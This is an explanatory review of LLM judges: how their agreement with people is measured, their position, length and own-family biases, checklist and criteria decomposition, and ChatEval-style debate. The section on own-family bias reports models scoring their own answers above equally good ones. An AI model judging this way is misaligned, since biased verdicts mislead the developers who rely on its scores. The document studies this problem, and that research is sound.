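# Decomposed and Multi-Agent LLM Judges, and Why Their Written Reasons Are Hard to Verify

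## How a language model judges text, and how its agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores or compares texts, usually the answers of other language models. Developers use judges to compare versions of a chatbot, monitor the quality of a live product and produce feedback for training other models. The practice spread from 2023, when chatbots had begun to write long, open-ended answers that can't be checked against an answer key. A judge returns a verdict, which may be a score, a winner or a tie. Many judges also write a rationale, which gives reasons for the verdict. A bad judge can rank the worse of two models first or reinforce the wrong behaviour in a model being trained, so researchers check judges against human raters.

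### A judging prompt and its output

A judge needs no special machinery. For a pairwise comparison, a developer might send a model the following instruction, with the texts attached:

> Below are a user's questions and the replies of two assistants, A and B. Decide which assistant served the user better, considering accuracy, relevance and detail. Ignore the order of the replies. Compare them in a few sentences, then end with "A", "B" or "tie".

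*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) includes a real case in which a user asked what happens when the US Federal Reserve buys bonds, then asked for three examples of how this affects daily life. Assistant A, a model without chat training, offered three variations on "increasing the money supply". Assistant B wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. In its rationale, the judge, OpenAI's GPT-4, faulted A for repetition and a lack of clear examples, and described B's reply as "relevant and accurate". Its verdict was that B's reply was better.

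Most readers would also choose B, so the verdict is sensible, but one of the reasons for it is false. According to B's paragraph on interest rates, the central bank's bond purchases may make mortgages and car loans more expensive, when buying bonds normally pushes rates down.

For a score, the developer shows one reply and asks for a number:

> Below are a user's question and one assistant's reply. Rate the reply from 1 to 10 for accuracy, relevance and detail. Give your reasons briefly and end with the number.

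Given B's reply, a careful judge might write: "The reply gives three relevant examples in plain language, but it gets the effect on interest rates backwards. I give it a 6."

Comparing every pair of models soon takes too many judgments, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Single scores require fewer judgments, but they blur small differences and drift more when the developer changes the judge model. The two formats can also give conflicting results. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B to score answers on a five-point scale and then to compare them in pairs, and the results conflicted for 23% of pairs. Some of these conflicts reflect only the coarseness of the scale, since the count includes pairs with equal scores where the direct comparison still picked a winner. Coarseness doesn't explain why the comparisons were also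 inconsistent with each other in 15% of the small sets of answers they examined. In those sets, the comparisons ran in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), or A tied with B and B with C while A and C did not tie. Wang and colleagues reduced the rate of conflict between scores and comparisons to 15%, and the rate of inconsistency among comparisons to 4%. For scores, they used a finer scale and averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. For unclear comparisons, they decided the result using either the model's probabilities or a measure of how predictable the text was to the model.

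### Why model judges replaced word counts

The older automatic metrics, BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries, count the words and short phrases that a text shares with a human-written reference. This works tolerably when good answers resemble each other. But one test question written by Zheng and colleagues asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and two excellent posts may share almost no phrases, while a poor one may reuse half the reference's vocabulary. Many open-ended questions also have no reference.

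Multiple-choice tests barely separated chat-trained models from the raw models underneath, although users strongly preferred the chat-trained ones. Human ratings did separate them but were slow and expensive to collect, so Zheng and colleagues proposed using GPT-4 instead. They tested it on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with follow-ups and about 3,000 expert votes, and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. GPT-4 matched the human preference more than 80% of the time, roughly as often as people matched each other. This result did much to win acceptance for LLM judges, but the 80% figure needs some explanation.

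### Accuracy, kappa and rank correlation

Accuracy, the simplest measure, is the share of items on which the judge's verdict matches the human label, which is often the majority vote of several raters. It doesn't correct for chance agreement. Two raters who each choose answer A most of the time will often agree even if they ignore the texts.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Write pₒ for the observed agreement and pₑ for the agreement that chance alone would give, considering how often each rater uses each label. Then

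κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Suppose a judge and a person agree on 80% of comparisons, and each chooses answer A 70% of the time. If their choices were unrelated, both would pick A 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time and both would pick B 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52, which means they reached about half of the possible agreement beyond chance.

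In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges from nine providers. They found that raw agreement of about 85% on MT-Bench corresponded to a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of only about 0.48. Chance probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if there were two possible answers that won equally often. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that people labelled a tie. If kappa includes those comparisons, disagreements over what counts as a tie would account for much of the gap. Either way, an agreement figure is hard to interpret without knowing how ties were handled.

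Agreement on scores is usually measured by rank correlation. Spearman's correlation orders the texts once by human score and once by the judge's score, then compares the two orders. It is 1 if they match, −1 if one reverses the other and near 0 if they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. A judge that swaps the best two of four answers and ranks the other two correctly has a correlation of 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Because only the order counts, a judge that marks every text two points too low can still reach 1. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) therefore also reports the average offset from human scores.

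### People disagree too

All these measures use human labels as the standard, and those labels are noisy. In *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025), three trained raters scored each of more than 5,000 model answers on qualities such as completeness and conciseness. All three gave the same score 81% of the time. Yet Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that handles several raters and ordered scales, averaged only 0.28, because the scores were heavily skewed, which makes chance agreement very likely. LLM judges tracked human scores most closely on the qualities where the raters agreed most.

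A judge's agreement rate therefore needs to be shown beside the rate at which people agree with each other, as *PromptOps* (2026) also recommends. But the human rate isn't a strict upper limit. Suppose each rater departs at random from the majority view on one comparison in ten. Two raters will then agree on 82% of comparisons, while a judge that always gave the majority view would match any single rater on 90%, which is above the human rate but still short of 100%. It is easier to make the opposite error and overrate a poor judge. Where people split evenly, a coin toss agrees with a rater about as often as another rater does, so a poor judge can appear to match human performance on a test set with many such comparisons.

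Some studies avoid the expense of human labels by checking one model against a stronger one. This measures agreement between models, not agreement with people, and two models can agree because they make the same mistake. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even across companies.

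### Position, length and family

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. To test for it, researchers have the judge compare each pair of answers twice, reversing the order the second time. When Zheng and colleagues did this with very similar answers, GPT-4 kept its choice in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 in 24%. This is a hard test, since even people may see no difference between such answers. The standard precaution is to award a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and otherwise record a tie. This requires two judgments per pair and keeps position from deciding the result, but it doesn't establish which answer is better.

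A judge can also be repeatable without being sound. One that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Norman and colleagues found that two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B, each gave nearly identical verdicts when rerun but strongly favored answers in one position.

Length bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of their content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and padded each with a reworded copy of its list. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 only 9%. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges, which suggests that the problem has faded. It may not be gone, though, because a correlation over ordinary answers is a less demanding test than deliberate padding, and *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) still found length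 bias in three of its four judges.

Own-family bias, a preference for answers from the judge's own model or related models, is harder to measure because a strong model's answers may be better. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 25% higher, but they had too little data to conclude that this was bias. Spiliopoulou and colleagues separated the two explanations with a regression that predicted each judge's score from the human score for the same answer, with one added term for the judge's own answers and another for answers from related models. If the first term is positive, the judge scores its own answers above equally good answers from others. That term was positive for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, close to zero for older Claude models and negative for Llama 3 8B.

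More recent evidence that models favour their own answers is less mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. Every model favoured its own, including two Qwen models whose answers the panel as a whole ranked last. Neither answer quality, presentation order, nor being told which model wrote each answer explained the effect. The swap test does not detect this bias, because a judge that prefers its own answer in both orders passes it.

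### How good judges were in 2026

The study by Norman and colleagues includes models released up to spring 2026 and applies the same rules to old and new ones. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred. JudgeBench contains pairs of answers in areas such as mathematics and coding, where one answer is objectively correct. In the table, position bias is how far one position's share of wins is from 50%.

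| Judge | Agreement, MT-Bench | Kappa, MT-Bench | Agreement, JudgeBench | Kappa, JudgeBench | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 83.2% | 0.45 | 66.7% | 0.31 | 0.045 |
| Qwen 3 8B (2025) | 81.0% | 0.41 | 64.5% | 0.29 | 0.192 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 83.6% | 0.46 | 81.2% | 0.61 | 0.083 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) | 84.9% | 0.51 | 96.4% | 0.84 | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 84.8% | 0.49 | 95.6% | 0.88 | 0.004 |

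When *JudgeBench* (2024) appeared, a judge built on GPT-4o scored 57%, under different scoring rules. The best judges now get nearly all of these pairs right. On MT-Bench, however, judges have improved by less than two percentage points in two years. The most likely reason is that the labels record preferences on which people agree with each other only about four times in five, and GPT-4o already agreed with people about that often.

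*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on a harder judgment, predicting which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. Ten researchers scored 135 model-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test uses 92 pairs in which one researcher felt strongly confident and scored the proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' scores agreed with that researcher's preference an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Those others included Anthropic's Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although both were among the leaders on general benchmarks for AI agents.

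With 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The human figure is also uncertain. A stricter count gives 83%, but it uses only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals. A reader of the *TASTE* announcement on the forum LessWrong objected that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal and that the models had worked briefly and without web search. Fable 5 rose from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest, but no other model improved consistently with more effort.

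The models also showed familiar biases. Reversing the order of two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. Baig and colleagues noticed this in the short justifications they had asked the models to write, and tested it by removing the question. Accuracy rose by 17 points on the affected pairs, but there were only 18 of them, so the gain was about three pairs.

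Results like these have raised two hopes. The first is that judges will agree better with people if each decision is smaller, or if several models vote or argue before deciding. In *TASTE*, discussion among people had mixed results. Their agreement with outside researchers rose from 59% to 68% on judgments held with strong confidence, but fell from 53% to 49% over all judgments. The second hope is that a person can read a judge's reasons and see whether its verdict deserves trust. Zheng and colleagues counted this, alongside scale, as a main advantage of LLM judges. It works only if the reasons are true and are the ones that produced the verdict.

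## Splitting a judgment into criteria, checklists and claims

Decomposition means splitting one judgment into smaller ones and combining the results into a verdict. The idea is that a judge that errs on "Which reply is better?" may err less on narrower questions. When comparing replies to MT-Bench's request for a travel blog post about Hawaii, a judge can score each post on a list of criteria, such as relevance and clarity. It can instead use a checklist of yes/no questions, such as "Does the post name a must-see attraction?", and count the yeses. Or it can extract and look up each atomic claim, meaning a statement small enough to be true or false on its own, such as "Honolulu is on Oahu".

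### Scoring one criterion at a time

*Branch-Solve-Merge Improves Large Language Model Evaluation and Generation* (Saha, Levy and colleagues, 2023) describes an early method of this kind. The model first sees only the user's question and lists up to five criteria, each with a short description. It then receives the question, both replies and one criterion, with an instruction to consider only that criterion, and gives each reply a score from 1 to 5 with an explanation. Each criterion gets a separate call, so the scores can't influence one another. A program adds up each reply's scores, and the reply with the higher total wins. To guard against position bias, the procedure runs with the replies in both orders. Five criteria require ten scoring calls plus the call that lists the criteria, while an undivided judge that also compares both orders needs two calls.

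Saha and colleagues tested this on MT-Bench, with 300 comparisons in each subject area. Llama-2-70B's agreement with people rose from 43% to 55% on writing questions and from 46% to 72% on science questions, where it matched GPT-4 at the time. GPT-4's agreement on writing questions rose less, from 59% to 62%, a difference of roughly nine comparisons.

Some of this improvement comes from repeating the judgment. When Llama-2-70B made the whole judgment as many times as there were criteria and the majority verdict was used, it agreed with people on 52% of writing comparisons. Splitting the judgment added only three points to that, but it had a larger effect on position bias. Reversing the order of the replies changed 52% of the undivided judge's verdicts, 36% of the majority verdicts and 17% of the verdicts built from criteria. Listing criteria didn't improve agreement by itself, which stayed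 at 43% when the model wrote the list but scored everything in one call. In a smaller test with 100 comparisons, agreement was 50% with at most two criteria, 53% with four and 52% with five, so longer lists didn't keep raising it.

Adding up raw scores treats every criterion as equally important. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DnA-Eval*, borrowed from the rubrics teachers use and gave each criterion a weight. The model proposes the weights as percentages after reading the question but not the replies, which also keeps it from choosing weights to suit a favourite. It scores both replies on each criterion in a separate call, because scores written in one answer tend to pull each other up or down. A program then computes each reply's total:

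S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

Here sⱼ is the reply's score on criterion j, wⱼ is that criterion's weight, and the weights add up to 100%. If accuracy counts for 50%, relevance for 30% and creativity for 20%, a reply with scores of 4, 5 and 2 gets 2.0 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 3.9.

A program combines the scores because language models are unreliable at this arithmetic. When Li and colleagues had the models merge the separate scores themselves, without a calculator, agreement with people fell in most of the tests. Mistral-7B's agreement dropped from 39% to 28% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, an instruction-following test that includes response pairs designed to mislead judges. GPT-4's dropped only from 77.1% to 75.5%.

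The headline gain in *DnA-Eval*, 39.6%, is the relative increase in GPT-4's agreement on FairEval, a set of 80 questions, from 42.4% to 59.1% with ties excluded. Those percentages fit 28 and 39 correct choices out of 66, so the gain comes from a difference of about eleven comparisons. On adversarial LLMBar, GPT-4 rose from 70.8% to 77.1%, but it reached 75.2% just by explaining itself before scoring. On 400 MT-Bench comparisons, its agreement rose from 74.4% to 78.4% with ties excluded but fell from 67.8% to 65.3% with ties included. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 noticed small differences where people had recorded a tie. The arithmetic may also contribute to the drop, since two weighted sums are seldom exactly equal.

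### Replacing scores with yes/no questions

A judge scoring on a scale from 1 to 5 has to decide what separates a 3 from a 4, and a checklist removes that decision. In *CheckEval* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024), a person divides a quality such as fluency into parts and writes a few questions for each part, such as "Are all words in the sentence spelled correctly?" GPT-4o then adds related questions, such as whether every sentence is complete, and more specific ones, such as whether names are spelled correctly. It also removes questions that overlap, that belong to another quality, or for which a yes would not mean a better text. The judge answers the remaining questions, and the score is the share answered yes, so 15 out of 20 gives 0.75. Lee and colleagues gave the first step to people because models working alone mixed up qualities such as coherence and fluency.

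CheckEval applies the same checklist to every text in a dataset, while TICK, proposed in *TICKing All the Boxes* (Cook et al., 2024), has a model write a new one for each instruction, usually with two to eight questions. If a user asks for a 250-word recommendation letter, one question will be whether the letter has about 250 words. No human has to write the checklist, and its questions fit the request closely. The judge agreed exactly with human preferences 52.2% of the time with TICK, compared with 46.4% with direct scoring. When a model revised its answers using its own checklist results as feedback, its score on the reasoning tasks of LiveBench, a general benchmark, rose by 7.8 points.

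Many variants followed. *AutoChecklist* (Zhou and Tan, 2026) collects ten of them in one software library and sorts them by where their questions come from. TICK draws its questions from the instruction, and some related methods also use a reference answer. Other methods generate good and bad answers to the instruction and ask a model what separates them. These methods all write a separate list for each instruction. A single list for a whole dataset can be based on experts' definitions of quality, as in CheckEval, on reviewers' comments, or on sessions in which people and models think aloud while judging.

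The library can also put all the questions in one call or make a separate call for each. A single call is much cheaper because the judge reads the text only once. Lee and colleagues saw no noticeable difference in a pilot test, so they used single calls, and judging 1,600 summaries with GPT-4o cost about $22. But in a single call, the judge's earlier answers are part of the input for later ones, so one misreading can affect several answers. Separate calls prevent this. They also suit long documents, because each question can have its own evidence. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (van der Kuil, Messina Coimbra and colleagues, 2026) tested this on research papers, using a search step to pick the ten passages most relevant to each question and giving the judge only those.

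### How weights can reverse a verdict

Suppose a user asks, "Explain to a ten-year-old, in at most two sentences, why we have seasons." Answer A reads: "In summer the Earth moves closer to the Sun, and in winter it moves away. It's like stepping toward a campfire and back." Answer B reads: "The Earth's rotational axis has an inclination of about 23 degrees from the perpendicular to its orbital plane. The hemisphere that leans toward the Sun receives more direct light and has summer. Six months later it leans away and has winter."

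Answer A repeats a common mistake. The Earth is closest to the Sun in early January, during the northern winter. Answer B gives the right cause, but it is too long and too technical. A judge given five yes/no questions might answer them as follows.

| Question | Answer A | Answer B | Equal weights | Correctness first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give the right cause? | No | Yes | 20% | 60% |
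| Does it cover both summer and winter? | Yes | Yes | 20% | 10% |
| Does it have at most two sentences? | Yes | No | 20% | 10% |
| Would a ten-year-old know the words? | Yes | No | 20% | 10% |
| Does it use an everyday comparison? | Yes | No | 20% | 10% |
| **Total for A** | | | **80%** | **40%** |
| **Total for B** | | | **40%** | **70%** |

A wins easily with equal weights, but B wins if correctness gets 60% of the weight. The judge's ten answers are the same in both cases, and all of them are right. If correctness has weight w and the other four questions share the rest equally, A scores 1 − w and B scores w + (1 − w)/4, so B wins once w is above 3/7, or about 43%.

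### Checking claims against sources

Factual accuracy is naturally judged one claim at a time. A biography can contain dozens of claims, and even one sentence may mix true and false ones, so a single verdict on the whole text is not very informative. The best-known method is *FActScore*, which Min, Krishna and colleagues published in 2023. A language model splits the text into atomic claims. For example, "Marie Curie, who was born in Warsaw, won two Nobel Prizes" becomes one claim about her birthplace and one about her prizes. For each claim, a search step retrieves passages from Wikipedia, and a model decides whether they support it. The score is the share of claims that are supported.

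When people did this checking by hand, they found support for 58% of the claims in biographies written by ChatGPT. The automatic version estimated such percentages with an error of less than two points. Single decisions are less reliable than that figure suggests, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims partly cancel out in an average over many texts. A claim also counts as supported only if the chosen source supports it, so a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't cover counts against the writer.

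The share of supported claims has another weakness, which is that a model can score 100% by making one safe statement. Wei, Yang and colleagues addressed this in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). They replaced Wikipedia with Google searches and added a measure of how much a text contains. If a text has S supported and N unsupported claims, and a reader wants about K facts, then

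precision P = S / (S + N)

recall R = min(S / K, 1)

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

With K = 20, a text consisting of one true claim has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.05 and an F1 of about 0.10. A text with 18 supported and 2 unsupported claims has an F1 of 0.90. On about 16,000 claims, the automatic checker's verdicts matched those of paid human raters 72% of the time. The researchers reviewed 100 of the disagreements and found the checker correct in 76.

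These figures compare a claim checker with human checkers, not with a judge that rates the accuracy of the whole text at once. There is therefore less evidence that splitting improves agreement with people for claims than for criteria and checklists. Checking claims also covers only part of quality, since a text can be true in every claim and still fail to answer the question.

Splitting the reference answer instead of the text being judged makes it possible to catch missing points. In *AEGIS*, a benchmark for models that handle both images and text, Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) have a model turn the key points of each reference answer into yes/no questions, then score a new answer by the share of questions it satisfies. A missing point therefore lowers the score, whereas a claim checker checks only the claims the writer included.

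### When checklists improve agreement

The 2025 version of *CheckEval* has the broadest comparison between checklists and ordinary scores, covering 12 judges. The ordinary scores came from G-Eval, a common prompt for scoring each quality from 1 to 5. The table gives the rank correlation with human scores on two older datasets, SummEval (news summaries) and Topical-Chat (replies in a conversation).

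| Judge | Summaries, 1–5 score | Summaries, checklist | Conversation, 1–5 score | Conversation, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Mistral-Small | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| Average of 12 judges | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

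Checklists improve the average, but the gain varies between judges. It is largest for judges that used the five-point scale badly, and close to zero for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral-Large on most of the tests. Two judges in the table did worse with a checklist on conversations. Part of the gain may come from a finer scale, because a list of 25 questions allows 26 different scores. The baseline used a single whole number, although the original G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by their probability. The questions that GPT-4o added mattered less than the ones people wrote, since the averages were still 0.46 and 0.53 without GPT-4o's questions.

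Checklists had a bigger effect on agreement among the judges. On the summaries, Krippendorff's alpha across the 12 judges rose from 0.09 to 0.48. This helps a developer who has to switch judge models, though judges can also agree on a mistake.

*Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) examines when a checklist is worth using. It tests 48 combinations of eight judges, from 7-billion-parameter models to GPT-4o, and six ways of generating checklists. Each judge first judged every item ten times without a checklist. The study then compared never using the checklist, always using it, and using it only where the ten verdicts had been inconsistent.

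For pairwise comparisons on LLMBar, selective use made a statistically significant difference in 20 of the 48 combinations of judge and checklist type. GPT-4o and Gemma-2-9B benefited with all six types, while four of the eight judges showed no significant benefit with any. Using no checklist was the worst option for six of the eight. When the judges scored 250 answers from the InFoBench dataset from 1 to 5, selective use made no significant difference in any combination. Judging without a checklist was neither the best nor the worst option for any judge on this task, so the choice of checklist mattered more than whether there was one.

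The human labels may explain much of this contrast. On LLMBar, annotators agree with each other more than 90% of the time, because only one answer in each pair follows the instruction. On InFoBench, the correlation between expert raters is only 0.35 for the easy questions and 0.52 for the hard ones. Even a precise list can't recover a standard that the raters didn't share. Furuhashi and colleagues also examined the questions that moved scores furthest from human ones. They found that over 85% were reasonable to ask, and that most of those matched criteria people had written.

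Other recent results are favourable but lack a directly comparable baseline. Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy (2025), in *Checklist Engineering Empowers Multilingual LLM Judges*, gave a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, checklists built from both the instruction and the answers. Its accuracy on reasoning questions in 11 languages was 77%, compared with 64% without a checklist. On chat questions in seven languages the gain was smaller, from 72% to 75%, and in German accuracy fell from 75% to 60%. The figures without a checklist come from another team's study, so differences in the prompts could account for some of the gap.

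Zhou and Tan used a stronger judge, GPT-5, on 100 pairs of answers where people had preferred one of the two. With TICK's lists, the preferred answer scored higher in 75 pairs, lower in 10 and the same in 15. They had no GPT-5 judge without a list for comparison, so the result shows that checklists work with a recent model, but not that they improve its judgments. The ties occur because the score is a count of yeses, and two answers scored on a five-question list often get the same count.

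### Objections and replies

A list can leave out the question that matters most. Without the question about the right cause, the wrong answer in the seasons example wins by four yeses to one, and the result doesn't show that anything is missing. One remedy is to draw questions from several sources, since different sources can miss different things. When Furuhashi and colleagues compared generated lists with human ones for InFoBench, more than half of the questions appeared in both. The questions found only in human lists tended to concern the format of the output, while the generated lists often added questions about points the instruction had left unstated. Paid raters gave the criteria in *DnA-Eval* between 4.6 and 4.8 out of 5 for completeness, but a rater who reads a sensible list can easily overlook the same gap as its author.

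Checklists can also include requirements that the user never set. In one InFoBench task, the user asks only which programming language a line of code is in, but the generated checklist included an item on whether the answer recognised a particular function as typical of C. Human raters had given the answer full marks, and so had Qwen2.5-7B without a checklist. With the checklist, the model gave it a lower score.

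Overlapping questions cause a subtler problem by counting the same merit twice. In the seasons example, simple words and an everyday comparison both measure whether the answer suits a child, so suitability for a child gets 40% of the total when the questions are weighted equally. The usual fix is to remove duplicates. Lin and colleagues deleted about 20% of their generated questions by hand because they were duplicate or redundant. In *CheckEval*, people found one or two overlapping questions per quality that the automatic filter had missed. Removing them changed Mistral-Large's correlation with human scores on conversations only from 0.6451 to 0.6443. One duplicate hardly matters when there are around 25 questions per quality, but in a list of five it takes up a fifth of the weight.

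The complaint that people choose weights rather than discover them is harder to answer. Equal weights are also a choice. Asking a model for weights gives plausible results, and the models in *DnA-Eval* gave creativity more weight for writing tasks than for mathematics. But on two of the four datasets, their rankings of the criteria differed from people's rankings more than two people's rankings differed from each other. *Check Your Work*, by Cook, Rocktäschel and colleagues, instead derives weights from data, using each question's "discriminative variance", or roughly how well it separates answers. This makes a score more informative for training a model, but it doesn't settle which questions are important. A question about safety may matter more than all the others, even if it separates very few answers because nearly all of them are safe to follow.

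Finally, quality may not be a sum of parts. Brevity is worth more in a correct answer than in a wrong one, but a sum gives it the same credit in both. Putting more than half the weight on correctness ensures that every correct answer beats every wrong one, but the sum will still rank a short wrong answer above a long wrong one. A designer can instead give zero to any incorrect answer. Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy avoided sums by having their judge answer the questions it considers important and then reach its own decision. That allows for exceptions, but the decision no longer follows from the judge's answers to those questions.

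Comparing checklist totals with direct ratings gives a partial measure of how much information a sum loses. Lee and colleagues had three people answer the checklist questions for 20 summaries, and the totals had a correlation of 0.69 with scores that other people had given the same summaries directly. The sum therefore captures much of what people mean by quality, though 20 summaries are too few to show how much, and some of the shortfall must come from ordinary disagreement between raters. Yes/no answers probably suit long texts less well, since an essay may be coherent in only its first half.

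### What a reader can check

Decomposition makes a verdict easier to inspect, because a person can check each small answer without redoing the whole judgment. In an example from *CheckEval*, a chatbot in a conversation about rock concerts replied that it had probably heard this already, and added "I think it was really cool." People gave the reply the top mark for naturalness. G-Eval gave it 2 out of 5 with no explanation, which leaves a reader nothing specific to dispute. The checklist judge answered yes to seven of eight questions, for a score of 0.88. It answered no only when asked whether each sentence related directly to the topic. It answered yes when asked whether the reply was free of ambiguous phrases, which a reader may well dispute, since it isn't clear what "it" refers to in the chatbot's reply.

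Answers to single questions also show which questions are faulty, which an overall score would hide. van der Kuil and colleagues had five models apply an expert checklist of 21 questions to 38 studies of post-traumatic stress disorder. For each question, the model had to give a brief reason, quote its evidence from the paper and answer yes or no. Agreement with the experts varied widely between questions and was about 10% on the worst one. Guessing would usually do better, so the models had probably interpreted that question differently from the experts. Vague questions and those with an "if" clause caused the most disagreement. Agreement rose, even after correction for chance, once the researchers replaced vague terms with observable ones, split two-part questions and removed the conditions.

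When a program counts the answers, anyone can also check how they produce the verdict by redoing the sum, and can see how changing one answer would affect the total. This doesn't explain why the model answered yes to a particular question. It may have responded to a reply's confident tone when the question was about accuracy, and judging by named criteria can even make a judge more sensitive to irrelevant cues. A program can answer some questions, such as whether a reply has at most two sentences, which avoids this problem. For the others, a reader can compare the answer with the text, or with a source if the question is factual.

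People still decide how the list is designed, even when a model writes the questions. A reader can confirm that answer A about the seasons has two sentences and gives the wrong cause. Whether the cause should count for 20% of the score or 60% depends on what the judgment is for. A teacher checking facts and an editor choosing text for a children's magazine could reasonably set different weights.

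## Judging by debate between models

In multi-agent debate, several instances of a language model, called agents, judge the same item, read one another's comments and may then revise their verdicts. Researchers hope that one agent will catch what another has missed, and that agents with different instructions will together cover more of what people value. But a persuasive comment can also lead an agent to change a correct verdict to a wrong one.

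### How ChatEval works

The usual reference point for debating judges is *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which first appeared in 2023. All the agents in a ChatEval debate run on the same model and share one prompt template. The template includes the user's question, two answers, and instructions to discuss the answers with other referees who have the same task and to score each answer from 1 to 10 based on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. The parts that vary are the discussion so far and the description of the agent's persona.

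The personas include a member of the general public, a critic, a news author, a psychologist and a scientist. The critic is instructed to check for clear, fluent writing and to question the other agents' judgments. Chan and colleagues modelled these personas on earlier work about judging summaries, and some fit other tasks badly. The news author, for example, has to check consistency with "the original article" even when the task is a general question with no article.

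ChatEval passes messages between agents in three ways. In the one-by-one mode, agents generate comments in a fixed order, and each receives the earlier ones. In the simultaneous mode, all agents generate comments at once and receive the others' at the end of the round, which removes the effect of speaking order. The third mode adds a summarizer, an extra model instance that condenses each round. Agents then receive the summary instead of the full discussion, which keeps their prompts short.

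After a fixed number of rounds, a program takes a majority vote or averages the scores, so the agents don't have to reach a consensus. In the standard set-up, two agents take turns responding for two rounds, and the procedure presents the answers in both orders to reduce position bias.

### What ChatEval gained

The main test used FairEval, a set of 80 open-ended questions, each with one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a small open model. Three people had judged each pair of answers, and their majority verdict served as the standard. In the 2023 version of *ChatEval*, agreement with that standard rose from 53.8% with one agent to 60.0% with debate for ChatGPT, and from 61.3% to 63.8% for GPT-4. Individually, the three people matched the majority on 68.8%, 70.0% and 76.3% of the questions, but these figures are somewhat inflated because each person's own vote counted towards the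 majority.

The 2024 version gives averages over five runs, which are almost the same as the earlier figures. ChatGPT rose from 53.7% to 60.0% and GPT-4 from 60.8% to 63.8%, but part of each gain also appeared when agents voted without discussion. Two 7-billion-parameter models also improved, Vicuna from 45.0% to 52.3% and Llama 2 from 37.5% to 40.0%. With GPT-4, debate raised the cost of judging the 80 questions from $2.90 to $12.30 and the time from 10 minutes to 36.

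The personas seemed to matter a great deal. When Chan and colleagues gave both ChatGPT agents the same neutral description, agreement fell to 53.8%, the same as with one agent. They concluded that diverse personas are essential. Adding personas raised agreement to 62.5% with three or four agents, but agreement dropped with five. Extra rounds of discussion brought no clear improvement, possibly because the growing transcript made the prompt harder for the model to use.

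In the 2023 version, the one-by-one mode of message passing scored 60% and the other two modes 55%. In the later version, Chan and colleagues tried more combinations of agents and rounds, and all three modes peaked between 60.0% and 62.5%, so none has a clear advantage. They also built expert teams, including a coding team with an agent playing Guido van Rossum, Python's creator. These teams matched or beat the others in their own fields. But the 80 questions cover nine categories, with about nine questions in each, so a single question can move a result by 11 points.

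The second test used 60 conversations from Topical-Chat, each with six candidate replies. The table gives the rank correlation between the judges' scores and human scores.

| Quality | ChatGPT, one agent | ChatGPT, debate | GPT-4, one agent | GPT-4, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 0.474 | 0.441 | 0.532 | 0.630 |
| Coherence | 0.527 | 0.500 | 0.591 | 0.619 |
| Engagingness | 0.599 | 0.664 | 0.734 | 0.765 |
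| Groundedness | 0.576 | 0.602 | 0.774 | 0.722 |
| **Average** | **0.544** | **0.552** | **0.658** | **0.684** |

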